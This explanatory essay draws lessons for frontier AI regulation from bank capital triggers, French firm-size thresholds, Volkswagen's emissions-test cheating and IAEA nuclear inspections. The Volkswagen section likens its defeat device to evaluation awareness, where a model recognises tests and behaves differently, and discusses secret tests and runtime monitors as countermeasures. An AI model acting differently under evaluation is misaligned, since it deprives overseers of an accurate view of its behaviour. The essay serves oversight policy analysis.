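Frontier AI laws are too new to show how companies behave under them in the long term. Rules for banks, employers, carmakers and nuclear plants have tied duties to thresholds for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### Banks: a mandatory trigger that fired late

A US rule called prompt corrective action requires regulators to intervene when a bank's capital falls below set levels. Capital is roughly what a bank owns minus what it owes, so it absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the federal fund that insures them. Congress passed the rule in 1991, after critics blamed regulators for reacting too slowly to a wave of bank failures. The table shows two of the ratios that applied during the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that fell short on either dropped into a lower category.

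| Category | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | Core capital as a share of all assets | What the regulator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | Little |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Require a plan to restore capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Take stricter measures |
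| Critically undercapitalised | Separate test | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Generally close the bank within 90 days |

*Bank Regulation* (2011), a study by the US Government Accountability Office, found that 569 banks became undercapitalised or worse between January 2006 and September 2010, and that 270 of them failed. Of the rest, 223 were still in trouble at the end of the period, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, and only 30 had recovered.

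All 270 failures cost the fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without triggering the rule, and their median loss was 29.1%. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that the rule had reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, which is small enough that it could be due to chance.

The trigger was late because capital falls only when a bank records its losses, and by then its loans have usually been going bad for some time. At the start of 2007, bad loans made up 1.3% of assets at banks that later failed and 0.6% at healthy ones. A year later the figures were 4.5% and 1.3%. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010.

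This weakness was already known. GAO had found in 1991 that capital typically lagged behind a bank's other problems, and in 2007, just before the crisis, it again called capital a lagging indicator.

Many banks also declined too quickly for a rule that works in steps. Of the 270 that failed after triggering it, 108 were already significantly or critically undercapitalised when it first applied to them.

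Regulators had earlier warnings. GAO looked at 252 failed banks and found that 82.5% had been on a watch list in their last two years, with a median of 631 days between listing and failure. But among 60 banks that failed between January 2008 and June 2009, half faced no other enforcement action until their last 180 days. That share fell to 22% for later failures. The mandatory rule relied on an indicator that moved too late, and regulators could choose whether to act on the better indicators.

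GAO recommended that regulators consider additional triggers, tied to unsafe practices, for early and forceful action. It also asked them to consider higher capital ratios and thresholds adjusted for each bank's risks. GAO's statistical model, which included bad loans and other early signs of trouble, estimated that the 25 banks that never triggered the rule had an average failure risk of about 20% over the next year, compared with 3% for healthy banks.

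Adding triggers is difficult. In the 1990s, regulators tried to include a measure of how concentrated a bank's loans were, but could not make it reliable enough. The 1991 law also called for numerical standards on loan quality and earnings, but Congress made these flexible in 1994, and regulators then made little use of them. A more sensitive trigger also imposes costs on healthy banks.

Regulators defended the rule by saying that it had never been meant for so steep a downturn. They also said that it encouraged banks to hold extra capital and gave buyers time to examine a failing bank. The figures on failures don't capture the first benefit, because they leave out banks that stayed well above the thresholds. *Fixing prompt corrective action* is more critical of the rule, finding that the average loss rate was higher than before the rule existed. The depth of the crisis could explain some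 of the increase.

Regulators raised some of the ratios in 2015, but capital is still the trigger. Silicon Valley Bank counted as well capitalised until its depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023.

The delay between noticing a problem and acting on it is the part of this record that applies most clearly to AI. OpenAI's staff traced an alert to the right test in June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, but no rule required them to stop the test. An early alert could require a small step, such as a new round of tests within a month, so that nobody has to decide whether to respond.

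These statistics cannot be applied to AI. Banks report their capital every quarter in the same units, and GAO could check its indicators against 295 failures. AI developers have no common unit for dangerous ability and no comparable list of disasters, so nobody can calculate which early warning sign works best. AI may also leave less time to act on a warning. Most failing banks spent more than a year on a watch list, whereas Google expected only a few months between its cyberattack alert and the capability threshold.

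### Employers: the firms with 49 workers

In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. The firm must then set up and pay for staff committees, share profits with its workers and face higher costs when it dismisses people. A firm with 49 employees avoids all this, and far more French firms than expected are just below the threshold.

Economists call this bunching. To measure it, they have to estimate how many firms of each size there would be without the rule. Firm sizes roughly follow a power law, so the number of firms falls with size along a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Researchers can fit the line to smaller firms and extend it past 50. The bunching is the excess of firms over the line just below 50, and the shortfall beyond 50 consists of firms that stayed smaller because of the rule.

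Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They looked at larger firms as well as the bunching just below the threshold, because a rule that makes labour more expensive should make every firm above the threshold somewhat smaller, leaving fewer firms at each size above it. They estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

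Even such a small cost can noticeably reduce the number of large firms. Suppose that a 1% rise in labour costs makes a firm about 5% smaller, and that the number of firms with more than n employees is proportional to n^(−0.8). If the rules raise labour costs by 2.3%, each large firm becomes about 11% smaller, because 1.023^(−5) ≈ 0.89. The number of firms above any given size then falls by about 9%, because 0.89^0.8 ≈ 0.91.

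A similar cost in Finland had a larger effect. From 1973 to 2009, firms with more than about €50,000 in yearly depreciation paid roughly 2.5 percentage points more in payroll tax, and there were about 18% fewer firms above that threshold than expected. The shortfall extended to firms with depreciation more than eight times the threshold, so a study of only the firms just below it would have missed most of the effect.

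The threshold's cost to the French economy depends heavily on how rigid wages are. Garicano and colleagues put it at 3.4% of GDP with wages as rigid as they are in France, and at 1.3% if wages could fall freely. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated more than 5% with rigid wages and less than 1% with flexible ones. The finding that firms respond to the threshold is therefore much more reliable than any estimate of the damage. In their model, workers lose the most and small firms gain.

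Some of the bunching may also reflect misreporting. The French economist Philippe Askenazy and his co-authors compared firms' own reports of their size with payroll records and found much less bunching in the payroll data. Some firms had apparently hired a fiftieth worker without reporting them.

A developer can respond to a compute threshold in both ways. It chooses the size of a training run in advance, so a run planned at 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations needs to shrink by only 5% to stay outside SB 53, with little loss of quality. It also counts the operations itself, and may have some freedom to leave out those used for experiments or data preparation. Regulators would need an equivalent of the payroll records, such as logs from the data centre.

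The French evidence does not show that AI developers will keep training runs just below a threshold. The duties under SB 53 are mostly paperwork, which costs very little compared with a large training run, and a company that wants the best model has a strong reason to go far past the threshold. Bunching is more likely among companies behind the frontier, or if a law attaches expensive duties to crossing. It would also be hard to detect, because France has thousands of firms with about 50 employees, while only a few developers train models near 10²⁶ operations, too few to fit a line.

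Since 2020, many French duties have applied only after a firm has exceeded the threshold for five years in a row. The delay makes the fiftieth worker less costly to hire, but one that long would be useless for AI models that companies replace within months.

### Carmakers: passing the test and failing on the road

From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the US that passed the official test for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and contribute to smog, but exceeded the limit on the road. The test ran each car on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds that every manufacturer knew. Volkswagen's software recognised the sequence from signals such as the car's speed and steering wheel position, and ran the emission controls at full strength. It turned them down in normal driving.

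Regulators learned of this from a study paid for by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group. Engineers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars with portable measuring equipment on board. Their 2014 report put one Volkswagen's emissions at 15 to 35 times the US limit and another's at 5 to 20 times, although both cars had passed the test on rollers. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel car could meet it on the road.

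Volkswagen blamed its diesel cars' high emissions on technical problems and recalled cars in December 2014, but California's regulator retested them and found that emissions were still too high. In September 2015, while regulators were refusing to approve its next diesel models, the company admitted to using software that cheated emissions tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

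In 2016, Volkswagen agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion in the US, mainly on buying back or repairing cars and on reducing pollution. The following year it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in penalties. US law allowed a civil fine of up to $37,500 per car, so the maximum for the 482,000 cars in the government's first notice was about $18 billion. SB 53 also sets fines per violation, but a court might count the release of one model as a single violation, however many people use it.

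Besides using illegal software, manufacturers could legally design a car to do well under test conditions, just as an AI model can do well on questions that resemble its training data. Europe's old laboratory test was gentle and predictable, and the same research group reported in 2014 that modern diesel cars there emitted on average about seven times the legal limit on the road.

The EU responded by adding a road test with portable equipment, which new types of car have had to pass since September 2017. At first, a diesel was allowed to emit 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams. In 2020 the allowance for new types fell to 1.43 times the limit, or about 114 milligrams. Since then, the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. In the US, the Environmental Protection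 Agency announced that it would add tests manufacturers could not predict.

Evaluation awareness creates a similar problem for AI, and some of the same remedies apply. Testers can vary their tests, keep them secret and compare how a model behaves in tests and in real use. For behaviour such as scanning a network without permission, a runtime monitor can serve the same purpose as the portable equipment.

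Testing a product in ordinary use works less well for dangerous knowledge in AI models than for car emissions. A car emits nitrogen oxides on every trip, in the same units as in the laboratory, whereas a model's ability to help with a weapon may never show in ordinary use. Outsiders could also rent a Volkswagen and measure its emissions as sold. They can use a public AI model, but its safeguards hide part of what it can do, and they need the developer's help to access an unreleased one.

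Volkswagen's engineers also wrote the software on purpose, so prosecutors had people to charge. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Penalties for fraud would not prevent that, though they could still deter a company from hiding it.

### Nuclear plants: an inspection schedule based on time to a bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its basic unit is the significant quantity, which its 2022 glossary defines as the approximate amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The threshold is therefore precautionary, and inspectors do not have to show that anyone could build a bomb with that amount.

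The agency then estimates how long a country would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb, and uses this estimate to decide how often to inspect. The goals in the table come from the 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary and apply to countries where the agency has not ruled out undeclared material.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
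|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, not irradiated | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days from metal, 1 to 3 weeks from most compounds | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | The same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals only roughly match the risk. A country with plutonium metal could finish the parts for a bomb in ten days, well before a monthly inspection. This estimate assumes that everything else is ready and leaves out the time needed to assemble the bomb.

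Inspectors can choose their chance of catching a diversion in advance. Suppose a store holds 100 sealed containers with 1.6 kg of plutonium each, so a country that wants 8 kg has to empty five of them. If inspectors open n containers at random, the chance of missing all five is about

(1 − n/100)⁵.

Opening 37 containers gives a 90% chance of detection, which was the agency's "high" level in 2001. Opening five is enough for its "low" level of 20%. If the country instead took a little from every container, the inspectors would need precise measurements, and some of these would falsely indicate a loss. The agency usually set its statistical tests so that such false alarms occurred at most 5% of the time.

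Drawing a new random sample on each visit gives inspectors another chance to find the empty containers. Repeating an AI test does not help in the same way, because a test that failed to bring out an ability once will probably fail again.

Counting declared material does not show whether a country has hidden other material. The discovery of undeclared activities in several countries in the early 1990s led the agency to begin evaluating each country's nuclear programme as a whole. In 1997 it adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. AI rules have the same weakness if they cover only the models a developer reports.

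The other limit is access. Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. Israel and the US then bombed several of them, and Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the agency could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium in November 2026. At 60% enrichment, the level the agency last reported, that is about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors have been unable to check it for 17 months, though the goal is to go no more than one month between checks.

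Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen. At a meeting of the IAEA's board on 19 November, the US, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran to let inspections resume (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The agency can report that it has lost track of the material, but it cannot force Iran to admit inspectors.

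Two features of nuclear safeguards would suit AI. First, the interval between tests could depend on how quickly a model might become dangerous, as in Anthropic's early plan to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute. Second, an AI law could treat a missing test or a blocked evaluator as a reason for stronger safeguards, without waiting for proof of a dangerous ability. The IAEA similarly lists a refusal to admit inspectors as a possible anomaly, which it must resolve before it can rule out a diversion of nuclear material.

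Nuclear safeguards set thresholds by mass, which cannot measure a model's abilities. Plutonium takes large plants to produce, and any that is stolen will be missing from the stock, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. AI chips are more like nuclear material because they are physical objects that inspectors can count, but the count does not show what a model trained on them can do.

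Nuclear inspectors also have a well-established organisation behind them. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, they spent more than 14,000 days in the field last year at over 1,400 facilities. That is about ten days per facility. The EU's AI Office has had the power to demand access to a model only since August 2026.
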